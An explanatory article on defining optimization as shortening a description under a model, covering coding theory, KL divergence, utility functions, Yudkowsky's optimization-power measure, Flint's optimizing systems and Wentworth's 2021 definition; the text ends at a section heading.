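# Optimization as compression: defining optimization as shortening a system's description under a model

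## Codes, probabilities and the length of a description

Optimization as compression is an idea from the theory of agency, the study of what makes a system goal-directed. In the definition John Wentworth stated in 2021, optimizing a system means changing it so that its state takes fewer bits (binary digits, 0 or 1) to write down in a code chosen beforehand. Suppose the code uses the single digit 0 for "the room is at 20 degrees" and six or seven digits for every other temperature. A heater that brings the room to 20 degrees shortens the room's description, and so optimizes the room.

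The definition rests on two older theories. Information theory connects the length of a description with probability, and decision theory represents preferences by numbers.

### Short codewords for frequent states

A state is a complete configuration of the part of the world under discussion. Describing a state means picking it out from the other possible states. Shannon treated messages this way in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He set aside their meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, leaving only the number of alternatives and the probability of each. Two binary digits are enough for four alternatives (00, 01, 10, 11), three for eight, and in general log2 N for N alternatives, since each added digit doubles the number of possible strings.

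If some states turn up more often than others, a code with words of unequal length does better. Telegraph operators already used a single dot for E, the commonest letter in English, and longer sequences for Q, X and Z. Shannon gave a small example with four states:

| State | Probability | Codeword | Length in bits | Probability × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
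| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 1.75 bits per state, compared with 2 bits for the code with equal lengths. Swapping the codewords of A and D would make the description two digits longer in half of all cases and two digits shorter in an eighth of them, raising the average to 2.5 bits. Whenever the more frequent of two states has the longer codeword, swapping their codewords lowers the average.

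No codeword in the table is the beginning of another. Codes with this property are called prefix codes, and they need no separators between codewords. The string 0101100111, for example, can only mean A, B, C, A, D. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives a code that lacks this property, with 0 for a, 10 for b and 01 for c. In that code, 010 could mean "a, b" or "c, a".

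Short codewords are scarce. To see how scarce, match each codeword with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with it. The codeword 0 covers the left half of the line, 10 the next quarter, 110 the next eighth and 111 the last eighth. A codeword of length L covers a segment of length 2^−L, and in a prefix code the segments never overlap, so their lengths cannot add up to more than 1:

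Σ 2^−L(x) ≤ 1

This is the Kraft inequality. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the geometric proof, which also works in reverse. Given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can cut segments of the right size from the left end of the line, longest first, and read off a prefix code. The code in the table uses up the whole line, so shortening one codeword requires lengthening another.

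The best way to divide the line is to give each state a segment as long as the state is probable (the proof comes below, with KL divergence). A state x of probability P(x) then has a codeword whose length L satisfies 2^−L = P(x), which gives the formula for **description length**:

L(x) = −log2 P(x)

Each halving of the probability adds one bit. State D, at 1/8, is three halvings away from certainty and takes three bits.

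Most probabilities are not powers of one half. A state with probability 0.9 has a description length of 0.152 bits. No codeword has 0.152 digits, but the figure makes sense as a share of a longer message. For example, a machine might be on with probability 0.9 and off with probability 0.1, independently at each inspection. Encoding the results one at a time takes a full digit each. Pairs of results have probabilities 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, and reusing the table's four codewords for them takes an average of 1.29 digits per pair, or 0.645 per result. The best code for groups of three averages 0.533 per result. The limit is 0.469, the average of −log2 P over the two states. Shannon proved that a code for blocks of N independent results can come within 1/N of a bit per result of this limit, because the rounding up to a whole digit happens once per block. Grünwald therefore drops the whole-number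 requirement and treats any non-negative numbers that satisfy the Kraft inequality as code lengths.

### Codes and distributions as two forms of one thing

We can also recover probabilities from any prefix code by setting P(x) = 2^−L(x). The table's code gives back 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) describes a way to see this by feeding random bits to the decoder until it produces an output. With the table's code, a first bit of 0 yields A, so A comes out half the time. A 1 followed by a 0 yields B, which happens a quarter of the time. The decoder therefore draws states from the distribution that belongs to its code. If the code leaves part of the line unused, the recovered probabilities add up to less than 1, as though the rest belonged to an outcome that never occurs.

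A code and a probability distribution therefore carry the same information, and one can specify whichever is more convenient. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, a 2026 machine-learning paper, goes from lengths to probabilities by treating a measure of complexity as a set of prior probabilities, meaning those assigned before seeing data.

A person can use a code without believing that its distribution is true. Grünwald stresses this for statistics, where the process behind the data may be unknown or may not follow any distribution. The 2021 definition of optimization relies on this, because its code comes from a distribution chosen for which states it makes probable rather than for its accuracy. Description length here is always relative to a chosen distribution, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string on a fixed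 universal computer.

### Average lengths: entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

When states come from a distribution P and the code is the one built for P, the average description length is the **entropy** of P:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x)

For the table this is 1.75 bits. Counting yes-or-no questions gives the same number. "Is it A?" has two equally probable answers, so it gives one bit. Half the time the answer is no, and "Is it B?" gives another bit. A quarter of the time a third question separates C from D and gives one more. On average the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 bits. Entropy is 0 when one state is certain, and for four states its maximum is 2 bits, when all are equally probable.

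Shannon showed that, apart from the choice of unit, this formula is the only one that is continuous in the probabilities, increases with the number of equally probable alternatives, and adds up in the way just described when one choice is split into successive ones. He put little weight on this theorem and thought the real justification for entropy was its consequences. One is that no code can have an average length below the entropy.

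Now let the states come from P while the code was built for a different distribution Q. The average description length is then the **cross-entropy**:

H(P, Q) = −Σ P(x) log2 Q(x)

Suppose the four states of the table become equally probable and the code stays as it was. The average length is (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits. A code made for equally probable states would need only 2. The difference of 0.25 bits is the price of using the wrong code, and its name is the **KL divergence**, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler:

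KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P, Q) − H(P)

In this example, the terms of the sum are −0.25 for A, 0 for B, and 0.25 each for C and D. The code saves a digit each time A occurs but uses an extra one each time C or D occurs.

The sum is never negative, although single terms can be, as the term for A is. To prove this, we use the fact that the natural logarithm ln z is at most z − 1 for every positive number z. Setting z = Q(x)/P(x), multiplying by P(x) and adding up over the states with P(x) above zero shows that Σ P(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)] is at most Σ Q(x) − 1, which is at most 0. Changing the sign and the base of the logarithm gives KL(P‖Q) ≥ 0. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same. So among all codes, the one with lengths −log2 P(x) has the smallest average length for states that come from P.

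KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the system is always in state A, the table's code uses 1 bit each time, but the entropy is 0, so the divergence is 1 bit. If instead the code was built for a system that is always in A and the states follow the table, the code has no codeword for B, C or D, and the divergence is infinite.

The always-A case also shows that cross-entropy can fall even as the match between the two distributions gets worse. When the states follow the table exactly, the divergence is 0 and the average description takes 1.75 bits. When the system is always in A, the divergence rises to 1 bit, but the average description shortens to 1 bit because the entropy falls from 1.75 bits to 0.

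Many writers call KL divergence "relative entropy", but Shannon used that phrase for the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest value it could have. For the source in the table, that ratio is 7/8.

### Mutual information

Often one variable helps to describe another. **Mutual information** is the number of bits that knowing Y saves, on average, in describing X:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the average entropy that X still has once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup and a witness has seen which side is up. Without the witness's report, describing the result takes one bit. If the witness always reports correctly, the report leaves nothing to describe, so the mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if the witness always reports the opposite, since a listener who knows this can reverse the report. If the witness reports a side at random, the mutual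 information is zero, even though the report is right half the time.

Shannon worked out a case in between, a channel that flips one binary digit in a hundred. This channel transmits about 0.919 bits per digit rather than 0.99, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong and would need another 0.081 bits per digit to find and correct them.

The quantity is symmetric, because knowing the coin saves as many bits in describing the report as knowing the report saves in describing the coin. It also equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y), the number of bits needed to describe the two variables separately minus the number needed to describe them together.

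### Preferences and utility functions

Decision theory starts from comparisons between options. An agent, meaning here anything that chooses, has a **preference ordering** over a set of options if its preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent finds one at least as good as the other. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Completeness is more doubtful, since some options may be too different to compare. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with and less money.

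A **utility function** assigns a number to each option so that better options have higher numbers. Any numbers in the right order are enough for a plain ranking, but not for choices under risk, which require averaging the numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why with two even gambles, one between options numbered 2 and 4 and the other between options numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the best option's number from 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the four options the same but gives the second gamble the higher average, 5 against 3.

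Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used preferences over lotteries to determine how far apart options are in utility. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such utilities exist for any agent whose preferences over lotteries are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some lottery over the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries, with the same probability, never reverses the preference between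 them. The agent then always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

Many people violate independence in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, so no utility function can represent their choices as maximizing expected utility.

Even where the theorem applies, the endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and every new number is four times the old one plus one. An even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam is worth 0.5 on the first scale and 3 on the second, below Bangkok on both. In general, if u is an agent's utility function, so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b, because every expected utility changes by the same rule and the options keep their order. A utility function therefore has no natural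 zero or unit, like temperature measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences stay the same (Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale), but it is meaningless to say that one option is twice as good as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that these numbers also can't be used to compare people, since two travellers with identical preferences may differ completely in how much the holiday matters to them.

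Description lengths have a zero and a unit, which utilities lack. A state has a length of zero bits if the code's distribution makes it certain, and each halving of its probability adds one bit. Turning a utility function into a code therefore requires choosing a zero and a unit.

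## 2008 to 2020: hitting a small target from many starting points

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed a way to measure optimization in bits that requires a ranking of outcomes but no utility function. He sketched it that September in the blog essay *Optimization* and developed it six weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint defined optimization without a ranking in his essay *The ground of optimization*, as a system's movement from many different starting states into one of a few end states. John Wentworth's 2021 definition builds on both ideas.

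### From a ranking to a number of bits

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky argues that one can measure optimization by how few of the possible results are at least as good as the actual one. His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a car, and most of those that do make a worse car than the Corolla. Even shuffling just the parts of the air conditioner nearly always gives a Corolla without working air conditioning.

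Turning this rarity into a number requires two things. One is the optimizer's preference ordering over the possible outcomes. The other is a measure, a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. For a finite list of outcomes the measure can be a plain count, and for continuous outcomes it can be a length, a volume or a probability. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Note the outcome that the optimizer achieved.
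2. Collect every outcome that ranks at least as high, including the achieved one.
3. Divide the size of this collection by the size of the whole space.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that share.

We can write the same rule with probabilities. Let P be the **baseline distribution**, the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimization took place. The **optimization power** of an outcome x is then

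OP(x) = −log2 P(outcomes at least as good as x)

With eight equally likely outcomes, ranked without ties, an optimizer that reaches the second best scores 2 bits, because two of the eight outcomes, or 1/4, are at least as good. The best outcome scores 3 bits, the third best 1.42 and the fourth best 1. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good. A score based on the probability of the exact outcome would not work here, because each outcome has probability 1/8 and the worst would score 3 bits, the same as the best.

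The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to equal a Shakespeare play, but a chance of one in a million is only about 20 bits. The logarithm also makes the scores of independent tasks additive. Reaching the best of eight outcomes twice in a row has a baseline probability of 1/64, which gives 3 bits for each time and 6 in total.

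The score depends only on how the outcomes are ranked, so changing their utilities without changing the ranking leaves every score the same. The bits therefore don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, called this a defect, arguing that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. A reader blamed the problem being solved rather than the measure. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit of optimization then secures 0.99, and a hundred more bits can add at most 0.01. The reader thus explained how a high score can come with a small gain, but also conceded that the score doesn't measure the gain.

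A ranking alone is also not enough when an action has uncertain results. For that case, Yudkowsky proposed using a utility function and measuring what share of all possible plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen plan's. The person doing the measuring has to supply the probabilities, so if the optimizer knows the world better than that person does, its plans will look worse than they are and its score will be too low. If preferences are circular, there is no ranking to start from. In evolution, for example, one gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. Yudkowsky did not count this cycle as optimization.

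In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described the baseline in some passages as a random selection from the space of outcomes and in others as what would happen without optimization. *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a thread for people rereading the essay, opens with a summary that uses only the second description. The two baselines can differ greatly. Without any car makers, the atoms of a Corolla would mostly be ore and oil in the ground, which is not a random arrangement of atoms. The choice of baseline came into dispute in 2023.

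### Negentropy relative to a preference ordering

Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. Yudkowsky suggested that his measure is a system's negentropy "relative to a preference ordering". A reader later asked how the logarithm of a probability could be a negentropy.

The connection is exact if we keep only the information that the outcome is at least as good as the one achieved. With eight equally likely outcomes, the entropy is 3 bits. If we learn only that the outcome is one of the best two, 1 bit remains. The difference, 2 bits, is the score of the second-best outcome.

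For unequal probabilities, KL divergence gives the general version. Let A be the set of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and let Q be the baseline distribution restricted to A, so that Q(x) = P(x)/P(A) inside A and 0 outside. Then Q(x)/P(x) is 1/P(A) for every outcome in A, and

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log2 [1/P(A)] = −log2 P(A)

Optimization power is therefore the KL divergence of the restricted baseline from the full one. A reader discussing *Optimization* in 2008 had already suggested putting a different measure on the outcomes, normalizing it to a probability distribution, and using its KL divergence to measure the information gained.

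Entropy "relative to a preference ordering" differs from physical entropy, which cannot fall in a closed system under the second law of thermodynamics. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows how the switch is set. Forcing it into the right position removes one bit of entropy from it, and that bit has to go somewhere else, such as a photon of waste heat. A person who cares about the switch but not the photon has still gained a bit. This works only because most preferences ignore most of the world. Yudkowsky concluded that optimization would be futile for someone whose preferences covered every microscopic detail in a completely disordered way, because they would have no unimportant place to put the entropy.

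### The bits as evidence of an optimizer

Yudkowsky also read the score as a measure of how surprising such a good result would be if there were no optimizer. He said that it "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the revision of probabilities in light of evidence. Highly optimized events would then be strong evidence that an optimizer exists.

One reader objected that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so it includes results that nobody observed. Bayesian updating uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual event is under each hypothesis. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce something at least as good only once in 1,024 tries.

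The reader granted that Yudkowsky's reasoning works if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. If each score is rounded down to a whole number k, chance produces the score k with probability 2^−k − 2^−(k+1), which is 2^−(k+1). If an optimizer is equally likely to achieve each whole number from 0 to 99, the likelihood ratio in its favour is 2^(k+1)/100. For a score of 10 the ratio is about 20 to 1, and each further bit doubles it. Scores of 5 or less are evidence against an optimizer, since chance produces them more often than an optimizer would.

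So the objection is correct about inference, but the score still describes how small a target the outcome belongs to, and later work used it that way.

Using the score as evidence also requires some independent idea of what the optimizer wants. Whatever string of heads and tails thirty coin flips produce, we can imagine a mind that wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky proposed crediting a mind with preferences only when stating them shortens the description of what we observe.

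### Effort, trials and difficulty

Many readers in 2008 complained that the score ignores the work behind a result. One of them, named Toby, compared two tasks. In the first, a program must print 10 million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so a solution scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second task, the 10 million bits must form a music file of a nice-sounding song. Far more strings qualify, so a solution scores lower, although the song is much harder to produce. (The size of the reduction depends on how many files count as nice. A million times as many solutions lowers the score by only about 20 bits.)

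Yudkowsky answered that Toby found the first task easy because he had seen at once that a very short program solves it. Toby had done the real work, inventing that program, without noticing. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed or failed would find the song easier.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a broader objection in the discussion of *Optimization*. Some tiny targets in enormous spaces are trivial to find because the space slopes smoothly toward them, while some larger targets in smaller spaces are practically impossible to find because the space has no structure or a misleading one. Another reader, Phil Goetz, gave the example of making a list of numbers as close to all zeros as possible. Allowing larger numbers or longer lists can make the target an arbitrarily small part of the space without making the task harder.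 Legg pointed out that very simple programs on modest hardware would therefore get enormous scores on a scale meant to quantify the power of a mind.

Two tasks from the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* show the same difficulty. In one, x and z are numbers, and the program must find a y such that x + y = z. In the other, x is a logical formula, and y must assign "true" or "false" to its variables so that the formula has truth value z. One can set up the tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, which gives them the same score. Subtraction solves the first, but nobody knows an efficient method that solves the second for every formula.

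Yudkowsky did not dispute these cases. He replied that Legg was mixing up three quantities:

- **Difficulty** is the mental effort a problem seems to require, and it depends on who is looking at the problem.
- **Optimization power** depends only on how small a target the optimizer hit.
- **Intelligence** is efficiency in hitting the target, and he suggested measuring it by dividing optimization power by the resources used.

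Yudkowsky's example was chess. He argued that the world champion Garry Kasparov should be compared with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, rather than with its programmers. The programmers made one large effort and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, while Kasparov and Deep Blue both had to find good moves in every game. Natural selection has low intelligence in this sense. It has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it used a global ecosystem and vast stretches of time to do so.

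The distinction answers the objection that optimization power is a bad measure of intelligence, since Yudkowsky no longer offers it as one. But he did not specify how to combine time, materials and computation into a single unit, so the division by resources remains undeveloped. A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* wondered whether the right quantity was bits per second, but then noted that this rate would rise with hardware speed, and a desk calculator does not become intelligent when it runs a billion times faster.

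Exhaustive search raised a separate problem for the definition in *How to measure optimisation power*. A program that checks every option always finds the best one if it has unlimited time, so it would receive the maximum score. The author replied that the score belongs to the outcome a system actually achieves, so an AI that is destroyed after a year of searching without producing anything scores zero. His critic answered that ten minutes and ten years of the same search would then receive different scores. The author accepted this, saying that the score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and power supply, and that the definition fails only when used to rate an algorithm in the abstract.

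Other readers' examples show how little of the process the score measures. An AI whose only aim is that a certain coin not land heads can score only about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then surrounds the sun with machinery to check that the coin is gone. By this measure, a village idiot who happens to know the password to a huge forgotten bank account has more optimization power than Einstein.

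Scoring a single run can also mislead, as a reader showed with an eight-state puzzle. Six states tie for worst, x7 is better, and x8 is best. One machine always leaves the puzzle in x8 and scores 3 bits each time. Its total after two runs is 6 bits, although the machine is no stronger than it was after one. Another machine leaves the puzzle in x7, x7 and x8 on three runs, scoring 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits, or 2.33 per run. If it reaches x8 in 99.99% of all runs and was unlucky in these three, its true average is almost 3. The reader proposed keeping the original formula for the "pressure" exerted in one run and reserving "power" for the average score over all the outcomes a machine would produce.

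In his replies to Legg, Yudkowsky also wrote that an optimizer "squeezes the future into a particular region, across a range of starting conditions", but his formula left out the range of starting conditions. If a process reached its result through a single chain of causes, and any disturbance would have led to a different result, he saw no point in saying that it had a goal. The four steps above use only the final outcome, so they don't distinguish such a process from one that would have reached the same result despite disturbances.

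### Flint's optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an "optimizing system" as one that tends to move into a small set of states, the **target set**, from any starting state in a larger set, the **basin of attraction**, even if something disturbs it on the way. The terms come from dynamical systems theory, the study of how things change over time under fixed rules. The definition mentions neither preference orderings nor minds. Flint treats the optimizer and the thing it optimizes as one physical system and looks at where the whole system goes.

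His first example is a program that computes the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² = 2 and positive otherwise. The program starts from a guess, say x = 1, and computes the slope there, which is 4x(x² − 2) = −4. It then moves the guess downhill by subtracting a small multiple of the slope. With a multiplier of 0.001, the next guesses are 1.004 and 1.008, and after many repetitions they settle at 1.41421.

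Flint pointed out that the program still prints the same answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. Suppose the guess has reached 1.3 and someone changes it to 7. The next step gives 5.68, and later steps bring the guess down to the same answer as before. Few programs recover like this. Overwriting a variable in a running web server usually causes a crash or a wrong result.

Flint let the starting guess be any number, but the basin has limits that depend on the step size. With the multiplier 0.001, every guess between 0 and about 15.8 leads to the positive square root of 2. The corresponding negative guesses lead to the negative root, whose square is also 2. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there. At 100 the slope is so steep that the next guess overshoots to about −3,899, and each later guess is farther from zero.

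Flint's second example is a team of people building a house in a closed chamber with materials, tools, food and a plan. Left alone, the system moves toward a state in which the planned house is standing. If someone enters at night, knocks down a wall and hides some of the timber, the builders find the timber the next day and rebuild the wall. The basin is all the arrangements in which the builders can still do their work, and the target set is the far fewer arrangements that contain the finished house. This basin also has an edge, because scrambling the chamber's contents atom by atom would leave no builders to build the house.

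In both examples, a disturbance moves the system to a different state. If that state is still in the basin, the system goes on to the target as if it had started there. The condition about disturbances therefore follows from the breadth of the basin, provided the description of the state includes everything that affects how the system moves afterward. Changing the guess in the square-root program leaves the system inside its basin, but changing the program's code can take it outside.

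### Cases at the boundary

A satellite isn't an optimizing system, even though its path is regular and predictable. A small push puts it into a slightly different orbit, and nothing brings it back to the old one. Billiard balls in motion don't form an optimizing system either, because moving one ball by a few centimetres changes where all of them come to rest.

The bottle cap example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) by Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher. A cap makes water much more likely to stay in a bottle. If an optimizer is anything that makes some outcome more probable, the cap optimizes for water being in bottles, which Filan thought absurd. Flint's definition excludes the cap, as Filan wanted. Water that starts inside the bottle stays there, but water that starts on the table has no tendency to move into the bottle. The basin is no larger than the target set,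 so the system doesn't bring a wide range of starting states into a smaller set.

A tree passes the test. Cutting off some branches changes the tree's final shape, but it still grows toward one of the many shapes a full-grown tree can take. The target set contains all of these shapes, which are few compared with the ways to arrange the same soil, water and air.

A ball that friction brings to rest at the bottom of a valley also counts as an optimizing system. Flint accepted this result, even though nobody would say that the ball has a goal and his definition then covers almost anything that settles down. He treated the interesting differences between a ball and a team of builders as differences among optimizing systems, and he described them with further properties.

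Flint concluded that the universe as a whole is at most an extremely weak optimizing system, even though the second law of thermodynamics carries it toward maximum entropy from almost any starting point. Nearly every possible arrangement of the universe's matter is already close to maximum entropy, so the target set takes up almost the entire basin.

That answer depends on how the size of a set of states is measured, and the definition contains no rule for choosing a measure. Suppose a heater brings a cold room to 20 degrees. If states are thermometer readings, the heater takes many possible readings to one. If states are the positions and speeds of the air molecules, the heater moves the room into a larger set, because the warm room has more possible arrangements than the cold one. Whether the target set is small therefore depends on the level of detail used to describe the room. Yudkowsky's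 measure over outcomes has the same weakness, but he listed the measure among the things the user has to supply.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compared optimizing systems by three properties. One of them, robustness, is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how severe they can be, before it stops heading for its target. A self-driving car can still reach its destination after someone moves it to another part of the road, but changing a few critical bits in its computer's memory may prevent it from getting there.

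**Duality** is the extent to which a system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. The division is clear when a robot moves a vase, but it makes no sense to look for one in a tree, which grows itself. Dual systems tend to be robust only to changes in the part being optimized. The robot can cope if someone moves the vase, but slight damage to the robot may end the process.

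**Retargetability** is how easily a microscopic change can give the system a different target while keeping it an optimizing system. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory makes it move the vase to another corner of the room. No microscopic change can send the ball to a different place, because that would require reshaping the valley. The tree is in between, since growing different leaves would require changing the genes in all of its cells.

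| System | What it can recover from | Separate optimizer? | What changes its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Pushes that leave it in the valley | No | Reshaping the valley |
| Tree | Loss of bark or branches | No | New genes in every cell |
| Robot and vase | Movement of the vase | Yes, the robot | A few numbers in memory |
| Builders and house | Missing walls, misplaced timber | Largely, the builders | A different plan |

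The builders' row follows from the definitions. Replacing one sheet of paper before work begins, and changing nothing else in the chamber, leads to a different house. Being able to change the target this way separates the builders from the ball more sharply than robustness does, since a ball in a deep valley can also be very robust. None of the three properties shows whether the target is worth reaching.

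### The two accounts on 1,024 states

We can compare the accounts numerically using a system with 1,024 possible states, ranked from worst to best without ties. For Yudkowsky's measure, the baseline makes all the states equally likely. Flint gave no formula in bits, but the narrowing he described corresponds to a fall in entropy. If a system is equally likely to start in any of the B states in a basin, and equally likely to end in any of the T states in a target set, its entropy falls from log2 B to log2 T.

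Suppose a process takes all 1,024 states to four, each equally often. The entropy falls from 10 bits to 2, a loss of 8 bits. If the four are the best-ranked states, Yudkowsky's scores for them are 10, 9, 8.42 and 8 bits. The average, 8.85 bits, is higher than the entropy loss because his measure gives better states higher scores, while the entropy loss depends only on how many end states there are.

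If the four end states are instead the worst-ranked ones, the entropy loss is still 8 bits, but each outcome scores less than 0.005 bits, because at least 1,021 of the 1,024 states are as good or better. On Flint's account, a machine that reliably reduces any house to one of four heaps of rubble is as good an optimizing system as one that builds four kinds of house. Under a ranking that puts those heaps at the top, the machine would score at least 8 bits.

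A third process always starts in the same state and always ends in the best one. Its entropy is zero at both the start and the end, so it loses none, yet it scores 10 bits.

| Process | Entropy lost | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 states to the best four | 8 bits | 8 to 10 bits |
| All 1,024 states to the worst four | 8 bits | Under 0.005 bits |
| One fixed state to the best state | 0 bits | 10 bits |
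| Every state stays as it is | 0 bits | 1.44 bits on average |

The last row describes a system that does nothing. If its starting state is random, it sometimes starts in a good one by luck, and the formula counts this as bits of optimization. The average over the 1,024 states is about 1.44 bits, so a small positive score is by itself only weak evidence of optimization.

The fixed-start process also shows that entropy loss does not fully capture Flint's idea. That row could describe a line of dominoes whose fall closes the right switch, and which would fail if someone moved a single domino far enough. It could also describe a team of builders who find the site in the same condition every time but could have coped with many others. Neither system loses entropy, because each always starts from the same state. Flint's definition still separates them, because it also considers what would happen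 from other starting points. Yudkowsky excluded the dominoes in his reply to Legg, but his formula gives them the same 10 bits as the builders.

Yudkowsky's number therefore requires someone to supply a ranking and a baseline, and it changes when either changes. Flint's definition needs neither, but it gives no way to say that one target is better than another.

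## 2021: optimization defined as shortening a description under a chosen model

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agency on LessWrong, replaced Yudkowsky's ranking with a probability distribution. He cited both Yudkowsky and Flint, and borrowed Flint's example of builders. In this example, the model assigns a high probability to there being a house on the building site. A code built for this model has short codewords for arrangements that contain a house and longer ones for piles of lumber, so builders who turn the lumber into a house shorten the description of the site.

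### The definition

The formal version has four ingredients:

- **X** is the state of whatever part of the world is under discussion.
- **θ** stands for the parameters, which are the things that can be set one way or another, such as a building plan or a dial.
- **M1(θ)** is the world distribution, the probabilities of the states when the parameters have the value θ.
- **M2** is the goal model, the distribution whose code describes the state.

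A state x takes −log2 P(x | M2) bits to describe. Since the state is usually uncertain, Wentworth averaged this length over the world distribution:

L(θ) = −Σ P(x | M1(θ)) log2 P(x | M2)

This is the cross-entropy of M1(θ) and M2. An optimizer, on his definition, takes in a value θ and returns a new value θ′ such that

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ)

with equality if and only if θ already gives the smallest possible L.

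As a small example, we can apply the four-state code from the first section to a building site. The lumber can lie on the left or the right of the plot.

| State of the site | Probability under M2 | Codeword | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished house | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Half-built house | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Lumber on the left | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| Lumber on the right | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

Suppose θ is the builders' plan for the month. Under a lazy plan, the lumber will certainly still be on the left of the site, so L is 3 bits. Under a better plan, the house will be finished with probability 0.9 and the lumber will be untouched with probability 0.1, so L is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 bits. Switching to the better plan is a step of optimization, even though one time in ten the state at the end of the month still takes 3 bits to describe.

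X does not have to include everything the process affects. A reader of Wentworth's post proposed a counterexample in which a programmer speeds up a wasteful program on a busy server, and other tasks immediately use the freed capacity. The contents of the server's memory become more varied, so their description seems to get longer. Wentworth answered that the optimization compresses its target, here perhaps the program's running time, and not the whole system. Anyone applying the definition therefore has to decide what X includes before counting bits.

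Wentworth explained in the discussion that M1 is an observer's model of the world, while M2 gives the direction in which the world is moving. Neither model has to exist in an optimizer's mind, and there may not even be a separate optimizer. A physical system whose parameters change over time satisfies the definition if each pair of successive values meets the condition.

### Using the wrong code on purpose

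Information theorists normally treat a mismatch between code and world as a mistake. The textbook *Elements of Information Theory* (2006) calls it "wrong code" and calculates how many extra digits it adds. The usual remedy is to learn which states are frequent and build a better code. Wentworth instead changed the world while keeping the code fixed, so his M2 can be a very poor forecast of the site's current state.

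Leon Lang, who reviewed the post, compared Wentworth's definition to training a generative model in reverse. Training adjusts a model until it assigns high probability to data from the world, whereas Wentworth's optimizer keeps the model fixed and changes the world until the model assigns high probability to the world's states.

Because the code can be chosen freely, a state with a short description need not be simple. One reader wanted a wall with many cubbyholes and pointed out that holes make a wall more complicated. Wentworth replied that the code should then give smooth walls very long codewords. Suppose a wall has four places for a hole and its owner wants exactly two holes. Of the 16 possible patterns, 6 have two holes. If M2 gives each of those 6 a probability of 0.15 and each of the other 10 a probability of 0.01, describing a wall with two holes takes 2.74 bits and describing a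 smooth wall takes 6.64. The six wanted patterns cannot all have very short codewords, but their codewords only have to be shorter than the rest.

### Conditioning and intervening

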